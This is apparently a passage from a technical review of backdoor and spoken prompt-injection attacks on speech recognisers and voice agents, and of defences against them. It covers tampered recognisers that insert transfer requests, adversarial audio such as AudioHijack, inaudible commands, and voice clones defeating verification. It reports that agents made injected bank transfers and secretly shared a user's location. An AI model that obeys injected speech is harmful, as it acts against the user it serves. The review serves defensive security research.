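Krčo and colleagues repeated the replacement attack on other models and on four more actors: Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling. Whisper and Parakeet are recognisers, while the Qwen models are audio-native.

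| Model | Success, Dench | Success, average of the other four | False positives, Dench model | WER on FLEURS before and after tampering, Dench model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 1.7% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0.0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 3.8% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 3.8% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

Dench was an unusually good target, so her results alone would exaggerate the threat to an average person. Success with the other four actors also rose with the size of the Whisper model, from 26% for the small version to 87% for the large one.

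The false positive rates in the table come from celebrity recordings similar to those used in training. On FLEURS, the two Qwen models produced the attacker's phrase for 26% and 19% of clips, none of which came from the target speaker. A company using either model would probably notice this quickly. It would be much less likely to notice the tampered Parakeet, which produced no false positives on FLEURS and had a WER only about one percentage point higher than before the tampering.

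Results also varied between training runs. The 90.2% for Whisper-medium is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, one must have scored about 74%. Background noise reduced the average to 81%, and echo reduced it to 84%.

Limiting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone line reduced the attack's average success rate to 53%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. With three runs, this means the attack almost never worked in one and almost always worked in another. An attacker targeting telephone banking couldn't rely on a single training run, but could train several models and release the best one.

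People who sound like the target are more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. When Watts was the target, Whisper-medium produced the attacker's phrase for 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar voices. These false positives can also cluster in a few people. When Dench was the target, all 22 of Whisper-large's false positives among speakers with her accent came from two people. A test on a small group of voices could easily miss such speakers.

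### From the transcript to a bank transfer

Krčo and colleagues tested whether transcripts with the added instruction could lead to an action by giving them to language-model agents in a simulated bank. Each transcript arrived as the user's message, and software checked whether the agent made the $5,000 transfer. The table includes only transcripts in which the tampered model had inserted the instruction.

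| Agent | Transfers made from Whisper-medium transcripts | Transfers made from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The chance that one clip of the target's speech leads to a transfer is roughly

P(instruction inserted) × P(transfer made, once inserted).

For Whisper-medium and Opus, this is 0.932 × 0.823, or about 77%. For Haiku, it is about 45%. The attacker also gets another chance each time the target speaks. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one transfer by Haiku in three attempts would be

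1 − (1 − 0.45)³ ≈ 83%.

The agents complied because the request appeared to come from the user, not because strange wording fooled them, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*. Developers can train an agent to distrust instructions in a web page or an email, since these come from outside the conversation. Here the added sentence was part of the user's message, and nothing distinguished it from the words the user had spoken. Making transfers for the user is also part of a banking agent's job.

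GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may respond differently. Better reasoning can't recover information missing from the transcript, but a newer agent might still become suspicious if the transfer had nothing to do with the rest of the message. The test recordings were not banking calls, so the test doesn't show how agents would treat an extra payment placed after a genuine banking request.

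Checking the caller's identity doesn't solve the problem either, because the caller really is the customer, as with the misheard payment. Asking for confirmation may not help if the same tampered recogniser transcribes the answer. Speaker recognition software can also contain backdoors, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024).

### Retraining and disguising the voice

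A deployer can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on speech with correct transcripts. Krčo and colleagues tested this on models that replaced the words of Patel or Watts, using three sets of clean recordings. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards.

| Model and target | Before | After training on parliamentary speech | After training on other celebrities | After training on celebrities including the target |
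|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Clean training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even without the target's voice, so the main risk is to companies that use such a recogniser exactly as supplied. The backdoor was harder to remove from the audio-native model, where only training that included the target's speech removed it for both people. A deployer who doesn't know the target can't be sure of including the right voice, although a company could include its own executives.

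Other kinds of backdoor survive retraining better. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tampered with general-purpose speech models that developers adapt for their own tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning for speech recognition, one tampered model had a word error rate of 11.4% on normal speech and 98.4% when a siren sounded in the background. When the speech and siren played from separate loudspeakers in a real room, the error rate was still 83%, compared with 25% for an untampered model.

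Yun and colleagues could bring WER with the siren below 20%, but they needed at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and almost 13 times the usual training time. Removing the parts of the model that seemed most sensitive to the trigger reduced WER with the siren only to 37% and doubled WER on normal speech to 23%. This attack only disrupts the output and does not insert text chosen by the attacker.

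The attacker's goal also affects whether a backdoor lasts. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained the rest of an audio-native model around a tampered speech encoder, using clean data. A backdoor meant to replace the transcript stopped working completely, but one that made the model label speech as angry still worked 63.5% of the time. They suggest that clean training overwrites the transcript backdoor because a false transcript clearly conflicts with the correct one, while a recording can plausibly fit more than one emotion.

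Another defence is speaker anonymisation, which changes the voice but keeps the words. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods. The first alters the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but preserves rhythm and intonation, and it cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13%. The second generates the same words in a different voice, and it cut the success rate almost to zero.

The attacker can prepare for anonymisation by including anonymised recordings of the target in the training data. This raised the success rate to 74–99% against the method that alters frequencies and 53–91% against the one that generates a new voice. Krčo and colleagues don't report how often these models altered other people's anonymised speech. Some of the models may have learned to alter anonymised speech in general, which would be much easier to notice.

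### What a deployer could check

An investigator can't tell from the transcript alone whether the recogniser changed the speaker's words. A logged transfer request could read the same whether the customer made it or the recogniser added it. The trigger is the sound of the person's voice, which the transcript doesn't record. In a dispute, the log would even seem to prove that the customer had asked for the transfer. To find the change, the investigator needs the audio or the model.

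The simplest precaution is to know where the model came from. A deployer can get it directly from the original developer and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one, if there is one. This would detect tampering by a company that redistributes the model, but not by someone inside the original developer. Training data and other kinds of AI model need the same care. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run malicious code.

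A deployer who has the training data can search it for poisoned recordings, but this is unreliable. One method groups recordings by how the model represents them, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own group. When Fortier and colleagues used it with two groups, it mostly separated men from women. With four groups, it did isolate the poisoned recordings, but a defender wouldn't know in advance how many groups to use.

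Testing the finished model on standard recordings isn't enough either, because the target's voice probably won't be among them. A company could add recordings of its executives and other likely targets, and compare the transcripts with what they said. It should also compare the model's accuracy with the original version's. The tampered Whisper's WER of 13.2% on FLEURS might seem acceptable to someone who didn't know that the original scored 6.7%.

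Once the system is in use, a second recogniser from an unrelated supplier could transcribe the same audio as a check. An added instruction would be easy to find because the second transcript would have no matching words. A missing "not" would be harder to tell from ordinary disagreements, since the transcripts of untampered Whisper-medium differed from those of Whisper-large by about 11% of words on the celebrity recordings. A bank could concentrate on disagreements about the amount, the payee and whether the caller wanted the payment. An audio-native model may produce no transcript, so the bank would have to compare the second recogniser's transcript with the tool call.

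## Instructions injected through sound by a third party

In spoken prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in audio so that a model follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker can attempt this just by making a sound, whereas planting a false request through a tampered recogniser first requires access to the recogniser's model.

Spoken prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make the model break its own safety rules. A jailbreaker controls everything the model receives and can try again after each refusal. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) notes that usually only the attacker sees the result of a jailbreak, so people dispute how much harm it does. In spoken prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker controls only part of the sound, doesn't know what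 the user will ask, and usually has to go unnoticed by a person who is listening.

The two attacks also need different safeguards. The model should refuse a jailbreak request no matter who makes it, whereas an injected request can be an ordinary one, such as a bank transfer or an email, that is harmful only because the wrong person made it. A filter for dangerous content is not designed to catch such a request. Unlike the misheard payment, an injected request counts as a failure under the authorisation test described earlier, because the system wrongly takes the speaker to be the customer.

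### Sound as material and as instruction

Suppose a user plays a voicemail to an assistant and asks what the caller wants. In the voicemail, the caller tells the assistant to email the user's calendar to a stranger. The assistant should report this request and not act on it. But if the user then says "Fine, do what he asks", the caller's request becomes the user's instruction. A rule that the assistant must never act on recorded speech would therefore block some legitimate requests.

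In a text system, a developer can put the user's request in one labelled message and an untrusted document in another, although models sometimes obey the document anyway. This separation is harder in speech, because a live microphone delivers the user's request and any other audio as one stream, and the model has to work out which parts are requests. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) distinguishes using audio-native models for audio analysis, where the sound is material to examine, from using them for voice chat, where it may contain the user's request, material to examine, or both.

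### The first demonstration

In 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues showed in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that an attacker could put an instruction in a sound and have an unsuspecting user give it to a language model. For example, the victim might receive an audio clip by email and ask a chatbot to describe it. The attack works even if the chatbot has no internet access or other tools, because the user supplies the clip.

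Their first two ideas failed. Adding a spoken command to the clip had no effect because the models they tested weren't trained to follow speech. They also tried to make the model's internal representation of the sound match that of a written instruction, but the two kinds of representation were too different, and PandaGPT, the model they used for sound, compressed a whole clip into the space of a single text token.

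They then altered an audio clip until PandaGPT gave the reply they wanted, using the method behind targeted adversarial audio but with the chatbot's reply as the target instead of a transcript. In one example, a user asked about a sound and received a phishing message.

A second version, called dialogue poisoning, affected later turns. A chatbot M normally reads the conversation so far before it answers. If x₁ is the first question with its clip, y₁ the first reply and x₂ the next question, then the second reply is

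y₂ = M(x₁, y₁, x₂).

The altered clip made the chatbot state the attacker's instruction in its first reply, y₁, as if it were its own. The instruction then became part of the conversation history, where it could influence every later reply. In one conversation, the chatbot kept mentioning Italy. A misheard name can persist in a voice agent's history in the same way, but here the attacker chose what would persist.

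The user could see the instruction in the first reply, so the attack was poorly hidden. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also set no limit on how much they changed the sound, needed full access to the model, and presented examples without success rates. They showed that the attack was possible on a small open model, but not whether it would work on better ones without the user noticing.

### How AudioHijack works

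Chen and colleagues took up that question with an attack they call AudioHijack. It also works by forcing a chosen reply. If M is the model, x̂ the altered recording, c the user's request and r the reply the attacker wants, the main aim is to

minimise the average of L(M(x̂, c), r) over many possible requests c,

where L is again the loss, here measured on the model's reply. The chosen reply can be a tool call. In that case, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model that a request is genuine, because the sound pushes it straight towards writing the call. Teaching a model to be suspicious of instructions may therefore do little against this kind of attack.

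Some audio-native models make it harder for an attacker to calculate how to change the sound. They convert sound into tokens by matching each short piece to the nearest pattern in a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the match the same, so the attacker can't tell from it which changes would help.

Suppose that a piece of sound is at a distance of 1.0 from token A and 1.2 from token B. The model chooses A. If the attacker shifts the sound slightly, so that the distances become 1.05 and 1.15, the model still chooses A and the attacker learns nothing. AudioHijack uses the real choice when it runs the model, but replaces it with a blend of tokens when it calculates how to change the sound. In a simplified version of that blend, A's share is

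e^−1.0 / (e^−1.0 + e^−1.2) ≈ 55%

before the shift and 52.5% after it. The attacker can now tell that the change moved the sound towards B.

The attacker also doesn't know what the user will say. Chen and colleagues noticed that attacks tended to fail on unfamiliar requests when the model paid more attention to the request than to the altered recording. They therefore optimised each recording against many sample requests and added a term that rewarded attention to the recording. On the model Voxtral-Mini, recordings made for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal and on whether the attention term was used. Recordings made for many requests worked on more than 77%.

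AudioHijack hides its changes by making them resemble reverberation, the faint echo that a room adds to sound. People expect some echo in a recording, whereas added noise tends to stand out as an electronic hiss. On an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, this method scored 3.2 and a standard method that adds noise scored 2.2. Chen and colleagues calculated the 3.2 against an echoing version of the original, so it doesn't count the echo itself as a change. The scores suggest that the result sounds like a normal recording made in a room, but they can't show whether a user would become suspicious, because the study used no human listeners.

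### Thirteen models and three commercial agents

AudioHijack worked on all 13 models in the study, though much less well on one. Chen and colleagues tried to make the models claim that they couldn't hear, refuse ordinary requests, give false information, deliver phishing links, adopt a persona or misuse tools. Average success on new requests was between 79% and 96%, depending on the behaviour.

The exception was SpeechGPT, where the success rate on the goals that didn't involve tools was only 15% to 42%. It has 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two models that rely purely on tokens have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues suggest the short list gave the attack too few options. A short list would also preserve less detail of ordinary speech, so shortening it isn't an obvious way to protect a model.

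They tested tool misuse on the three models that could call tools. In the hardest task, the model had to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to an outsider. The attack worked 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The rate was lower on Voxtral-Mini mainly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack worked less often on longer recordings. By altering one short segment of a one-minute clip, Chen and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time in making a small model behave as if it heard nothing. The success rate fell to 58% when they altered a segment of the same length in a ten-minute clip, and doubling the segment's length raised it to 89%.

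They then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For the first two, the attacker had a public copy of a closely matching model. For the third, Voxtral-Small, they used recordings made for Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

| What the attacker wanted | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
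|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Deliver a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures overstate the chance that a new attack would succeed, because Chen and colleagues sent only examples that had already worked on their own copies. If 90% of attacks work on the local copy and 41% of those also work on Voxtral-Small, the success rate for new attacks is

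0.90 × 0.41 ≈ 37%.

The results for Voxtral-Small also show how much the attack depends on access to the right model. A phishing link has to be exact, and only one in seven was still correct when the language model changed. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between unrelated families of models is still too weak. A company is therefore more exposed if its voice agent closely resembles a public model.

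All these tests sent audio directly to the model as data, as a user would by uploading a clip. If a stranger played the audio through a loudspeaker, the sound would first have to travel through the room.

### From a loudspeaker to an audio-native model

Sadasivan and colleagues tested sound played in a room. They made noises that caused Qwen2-Audio to write a chosen sentence, such as a wake phrase followed by a request to send money. The noises worked every time when fed directly to the model. When they were played from a laptop and recorded on a phone, a noise made without accounting for the loudspeaker and microphone never worked, but one made with simulated distortions worked in all ten runs of the model. Telling the model to ignore background noise didn't stop it from writing the wake phrase.

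This test used only one model and one pair of devices, and the model had no tools to misuse. Sadasivan and colleagues note that it also left out real wake-word detection and the checks a bank would make before a payment. After the noise had passed through the air, a modest change to the recording's sampling rate was enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew about such processing could try to allow for it, as the researchers did for the distortions in the room.

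### Speaking over the user

An attacker without a copy of the model can use ordinary speech. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tests spoken commands that overlap the user's own request. The attacker disguises a synthetic voice so that people won't notice or understand it, but keeps it loud enough for the model to pick out. Each command begins with a phrase that makes it seem like an update to the current task.

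As with an attack on a single slot, the attacker exploits a session that the user has already opened. The agents that treated a television as the caller in the VAmoS tests had a related weakness, but here the attacker intends the background speech to cause a particular action.

Liu and colleagues built AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark of 2,160 attack samples covering eight kinds of task, such as home control and money management. They disguised the attacks in ten ways and grouped these methods by what a person would hear. The success rates below are averages across the methods in each group.

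| Type of command | What people hear | Samples | Success, 11 agents | Success, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | Little or nothing | 432 | 76% | 89% |
| Audible but hard to make out | Noise or distorted speech | 1,080 | 34% | 55% |
| Audible but confusing | Fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language | 648 | 57% | 80% |

The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average across all ten methods, and 69.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable agent. Success rates varied widely between methods. In the middle group, one kind of distortion worked on 75.5% of samples, while a whispered command worked on only 5.8%. Some disguises evidently hid the command from the model as well as from people.

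A model that understands many languages can act on speech that its user hears clearly but doesn't understand. The foreign-language commands exploited this ability, succeeding 72% of the time on average and 90.5% against Gemini 3 Pro.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is secure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, 27%, but it completed only 42% of users' own requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that understanding audio better may make a model easier to attack. Their results support this only in part, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests but followed 45% of injected commands, slightly below the average.

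The attacks also reduced completion of users' requests from 76% to 25% on average. Completion was often below 20% when the injected speech covered more than three quarters of the user's speech. These failures could reveal an attack, because a user whose request fails may look for the reason.

However, an agent can obey both the user and the attacker. With one type of inaudible command, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5% of samples and completed the user's request in 51%. These add up to 137.5%, so it must have done both in at least 37.5% of samples. A user who asked about the weather would then hear a correct forecast and have little reason to check what else the agent had done.

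### What a tool call in a sandbox shows

Liu and colleagues obtained the 69.1% figure in a simulated environment, where they gave the agents more than 50 simplified tools and recorded which ones the agents called. Another language model then compared each agent's behaviour with its response to the user's speech alone, and judged whether the agent had followed the attacker. Liu and colleagues warn that this judge can be biased, and that the recorded calls don't prove a real product would carry out the same action.

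A recorded call does show that the injected speech got through the model's hearing and reasoning and came out as a request to other software. What happens next depends on that software:

P(harm) = P(agent makes the call) × P(other checks allow it, once made).

Take the bank from the earlier examples, and suppose that its list of saved payees stops 95% of transfers to strangers. Then a 69% chance of a call becomes

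0.69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5%.

The 95% is invented, but it shows why a rate for tool calls can't be read as a rate of theft. The result is much worse for actions that usually have no such check. If an agent can share its user's location or search the web without further permission, the second factor is close to 1 and nearly every call does what the attacker wanted.

A sandbox also can't show whether a real user would notice the false request and object.

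### Tests in rooms and with listeners

The main benchmark combined the voices digitally, so Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks with real loudspeakers and microphones. Testing with real equipment matters most for inaudible commands, which depend on how a particular microphone distorts ultrasound.

At half a metre, average success fell from 69% when the attacker's loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was 90 degrees to one side. Distance also reduced success, especially for the inaudible commands. Foreign-language speech worked from further away, succeeding in 10 of 12 single trials on three models at distances of two to five metres. Twelve trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that an attacker wouldn't always have to stand next to the victim.

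The researchers also recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory to use a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial device whose assistant can operate other apps. Each volunteer asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route, while the researchers injected commands without telling the volunteers when. Each volunteer did ten trials of each of the three types, for a total of 600.

Inaudible commands led to the attacker's action in about 60% of trials, and few people noticed anything. Distorted commands often worked too, but people tended to hear them. When the commands used dialects or other confusing speech, many people noticed a voice but didn't understand the command. This might not raise suspicion in a busy café, where people expect to overhear strangers, but an unexplained voice in a quiet kitchen would be alarming whatever it said.

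In one demonstration, the phone's assistant turned on live location sharing in a maps app and texted the link to the attacker. This is stronger evidence than a sandboxed tool call because a commercial phone carried out the whole sequence. But the inaudible attacks needed an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which are harder to conceal than a phone playing speech. The volunteers also made the same request every time, and someone transferring money might pay closer attention than they did.

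### Does a transcript help?

Neither 2026 study tested a cascade, so they can't show whether one would have resisted the attacks better. Each design probably has its own weakness.

When a customer and an attacker speak at once, the recogniser in a cascade may transcribe only the louder voice, garble both, or transcribe both requests one after the other. In the last case, the dialogue manager receives both requests in one message with no sign that different people made them, because transcription discards the voices before the system makes any decision (*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, 2026). A developer would have to add a component that labels speakers to keep the requests apart.

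The transcript at least lets software check for unexpected requests before the agent acts. AudioHijack can use an innocent-sounding recording to make an audio-native model call a tool, without the instruction ever appearing as words that someone could inspect. To get the same result from a cascade, the attacker would have to make the recogniser write out the instruction, which is the harder kind of targeted attack on a transcript.

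An audio-native model could in principle detect that a second person made the second request, but it might not use that information. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* concluded that current speech models retain information about how someone speaks but fail to use it, and attributed this more to their training than to their design. The samples in which Gemini 3 Pro served both the user and the attacker are consistent with this finding, though they don't show whether the model had detected two speakers.

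In *Render Before Reading*, the closest direct comparison, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) asked two audio-native models questions about documents that contained hidden instructions to call a tool. The models received each document either as text or as synthetic speech, with the same words.

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction in text | Followed it in speech | Questions answered correctly when spoken |
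|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | 1.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | 15.8% | 93.4% |

The models mostly understood the spoken documents, so errors in recognizing speech can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with written examples, while speech often appears in training as something to transcribe, so models follow written instructions more readily than spoken ones.

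This suggests that a cascade could make some injections stronger. If a user asks about a recording that contains a hidden spoken instruction, the recogniser converts the instruction into text, which these models were more likely to obey than speech. An audio-native model that processes the recording directly might describe it instead of following the instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared speech with the original text, not with a recogniser's transcript, so recognition errors might weaken the effect.

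The advantage of speech may also shrink in a voice agent. Speech was only material to process in their test, but a voice agent has to follow spoken instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions shown as pictures, and the models became 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow malicious instructions shown the same way. Training a model to follow spoken instructions could similarly make it more likely to follow malicious ones.

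### Newer models

AudioAgentSecurity covers agents such as GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 3 Pro, and AudioHijack covers 13 models, mostly small open ones. Neither covers GPT-Live 1 or Gemini 3.8 Live, two of the newer voice agents in the VAmoS Energy tests. A 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, cited in Wang and colleagues' survey, found that vulnerability to injected audio varied with where the injection came in the recording and between models, so an average for older models is a poor guide to any particular new one.

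Results for written injections give some idea of how the language model in a newer cascade might behave. Zhang and colleagues collected attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours on them, and tried them all on simulated banking tasks. At least one attack worked on 14.3% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% with GPT-5.5. The rates were much higher for the smaller models, at 83.3% for GPT-5.4 mini, 97.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Voice agents have to answer quickly, so developers may be tempted to use smaller models like these.

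Even the low figures may not apply to speech, because the malicious text in the banking tasks arrived in a tool's output. In a cascade, a stranger's words arrive in the user's own message, like the instructions that the tampered recogniser added.

A full test would have to track who spoke, whether they were addressing the system, what they were allowed to request and what the agent then did. Wang and colleagues found that researchers mostly study these questions separately. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex models, covers part of the gap. It plays other people's speech to a model and checks whether the model's reply repeats it, answers it or treats it as a task. An agent could still pass if it answered its user normally while silently carrying out another person's request.

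## Checking the audio and the speaker

A voice agent can test incoming sound before the dialogue manager acts on it. Each test checks for an expected difference between attacks and ordinary speech, so it misses attacks that lack that difference.

| Check | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detection | The attack isn't speech | Any spoken command |
| Replay detection | The attack comes from a loudspeaker and the user's request doesn't | An altered recording that arrives as a file |
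| Synthetic speech detection | Artificial voices leave traces that the detector has learned | An unfamiliar synthesiser, or a real person giving the command |
| Speaker verification | The attacker sounds different from the user | A good clone, or small changes to the user's own speech |
| Comparing transcripts before and after altering the sound | The attack is more fragile than speech | A clearly spoken command |
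| Agreement between recognisers | A sound that misleads one recogniser won't mislead another in the same way | A clearly spoken command, or an attack that works on both |
| Source separation | The attacker's voice is distinct from the user's | A hidden change to a recording of one voice |

### Noise and loudspeakers

Voice activity detection removed some of the noises that triggered recognisers that had been tampered with, but it can't remove the voice of a television presenter or a stranger speaking a foreign language, because both are speech.

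Replay detection looks for differences between sound from a loudspeaker and a live human voice. According to Wang and colleagues' 2023 survey of voice attacks, smart speakers can do this with several microphones, and some devices compare the sound in the air with the vibrations of speech in the user's bones. These methods could help against attacks played in a room, but a telephone banking service has no such equipment at the caller's end. Replay detection would also flag a voicemail that a user deliberately plays to an assistant. Detecting an attack doesn't recover the original request, so the user would have to repeat it.

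### Detecting synthetic speech

Much of the research on fake voices centres on ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the fifth competition, which had 53 teams. Its recordings came from almost 2,000 volunteers using their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 people in studio conditions.

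The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Four of the five leading detectors in the category that allowed large pretrained models were later tested on other speech collections. Their EERs were 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 speech, but almost always above 10% on the others.

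Other detectors show the same pattern. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three Mandarin voice-cloning systems and tested it on 326 recordings, about half of them fakes from eight newer synthesisers. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites results for AASIST, a widely used detector, on fakes of public figures collected online.

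| Detector | EER on familiar kinds of speech | EER on unfamiliar speech |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | 3.3–4.3% | 6.9–26.6% |
| Hong and colleagues' detector | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| AASIST | 0.8% | 34.8% |

The ASVspoof 5 detectors make errors on fakes from old synthesisers as well as new ones. Their equal error rates were 10% to 12% on fakes from the 2015 competition, which used much older technology. They seem to have learned features specific to one collection of recordings as well as general signs of synthesis.

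Detection accuracy still depends heavily on which synthesiser produced the speech. In *RVCBench* (2026), the EER of AASIST ranged from 0% to 57% depending on the voice-cloning system. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best detector had an EER of 29%, and four had EERs between 47% and 58%. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to score fake speech as more genuine than real speech.

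Ordinary audio processing can also change how well detectors work. Compressing the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's EER from 27% to 48%, while adding white noise lowered it to 17%. That improvement is probably misleading, because Sharma and Wang's collection contains processed versions only of the fake speech, so the noise itself may have helped the detector identify the fakes. When Hong and colleagues tested their detector in noise, its EER rose from 0.8% to 16.2%. Training on artificially distorted speech reduced that to 2.6%, so developers can prepare for noise more easily than for an unknown synthesiser.

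Genuine speech can also resemble a fake. Some audio compression uses neural networks to rebuild the sound, much as a synthesiser does. Speech compressed by one such system was the hardest for ASVspoof 5 entrants to classify. The organisers warn that neural noise reduction may leave similar traces, so a customer with a noise-cancelling headset could be more likely to trigger a false alarm.

A company must also choose a threshold before it knows which calls are fake. The ASVspoof 5 entry that best separated real from fake speech gave scores between 0 and 1, so it would have accepted every recording at the organisers' preset threshold of about −0.64. A simple conversion of the scores largely fixed the problem. The EER does not reflect such failures because researchers find the best threshold afterwards, using the correct answers.

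Most of these tests use complete recordings, whereas a voice agent receives sound continuously. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied detection on streaming audio. Sharma and Wang gave their detectors up to four seconds of sound, but a caller who corrects a payment by saying "No, fifty" provides about one second.

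### Recognising the customer's voice

Speaker verification tests whether a voice belongs to a claimed or known person. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, describe the usual process. The customer first records some speech, which the system converts into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the voice. It does the same for each later caller and compares the two vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity:

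similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a is the stored vector and b is the new one. The system accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold.

This can stop a stranger who speaks in their own voice, but a voice clone is designed to produce a vector similar to the real speaker's. Hong and colleagues cloned 50 Mandarin speakers from 20 minutes of speech each and tested the clones on a standard verification model. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly accepted only 0.01% of other people's real voices. The clones from three freely available systems passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time. Their average similarity to the real speaker was between 0.56 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A stricter threshold would therefore reject many real customers along with the clones.

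A bank could require callers to pass both speaker verification and a test for synthetic speech. Suppose that it faces the most successful clones, that its detector makes errors 24.8% of the time on both real and fake speech, and that the two checks fail independently. The share of clones that pass both is

0.83 × 0.248 ≈ 21%.

This is a large improvement on 83%, but the detector would reject a quarter of genuine callers. ASVspoof 5 included a separate competition for such combined systems, and the leading teams put most of their effort into detecting fakes. Some used up to 12 fake-speech detectors alongside a single verification model.

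Speaker verification also has weaknesses that better clone detection wouldn't fix. It doesn't help when an attacker alters the customer's own speech or has tampered with the recogniser, because the customer really is speaking. An agent that checks the voice only at the start of a call may obey a second person later. An attacker can also target the check itself. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers first showed in 2018 that small, crafted changes to a recording could mislead a speaker recognition system.

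### Altering the sound and asking a second recogniser

WaveGuard, a detector from 2021, transcribes a recording before and after altering the sound, for example by changing its sampling rate or removing some frequencies. A large difference between the transcripts suggests an attack, because such changes easily disrupt adversarial audio.

In the payment example, a manipulated recording might produce "fifteen" before processing and "fifty" afterwards. A poor line could cause the same change without an attack, because it can make the recogniser score the two words almost equally. If a stranger clearly says "Send fifty pounds to me", both transcripts will contain the request and the check will not detect a problem.

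A system can also check a transcript without altering the sound, by running a second recogniser and comparing the results. An attacker who has prepared a sound for one recogniser may not know how to make another write the same false value. But the recognisers can agree and still be wrong if the attack works on both or if both make the same natural mistake, as they easily could by writing "Lester" for "Leicester".

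Innocent disagreements are also common. If each word in the six-word payment request had an independent 11% chance of differing, the rate for the two Whisper models compared earlier, the probability of at least one difference would be

1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 50%.

An agent that stopped whenever the transcripts differed would interrupt half of such requests. If it compared only the amount, it would interrupt 11%, which is still too many to treat every disagreement as an attack.

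### Separating overlapping voices

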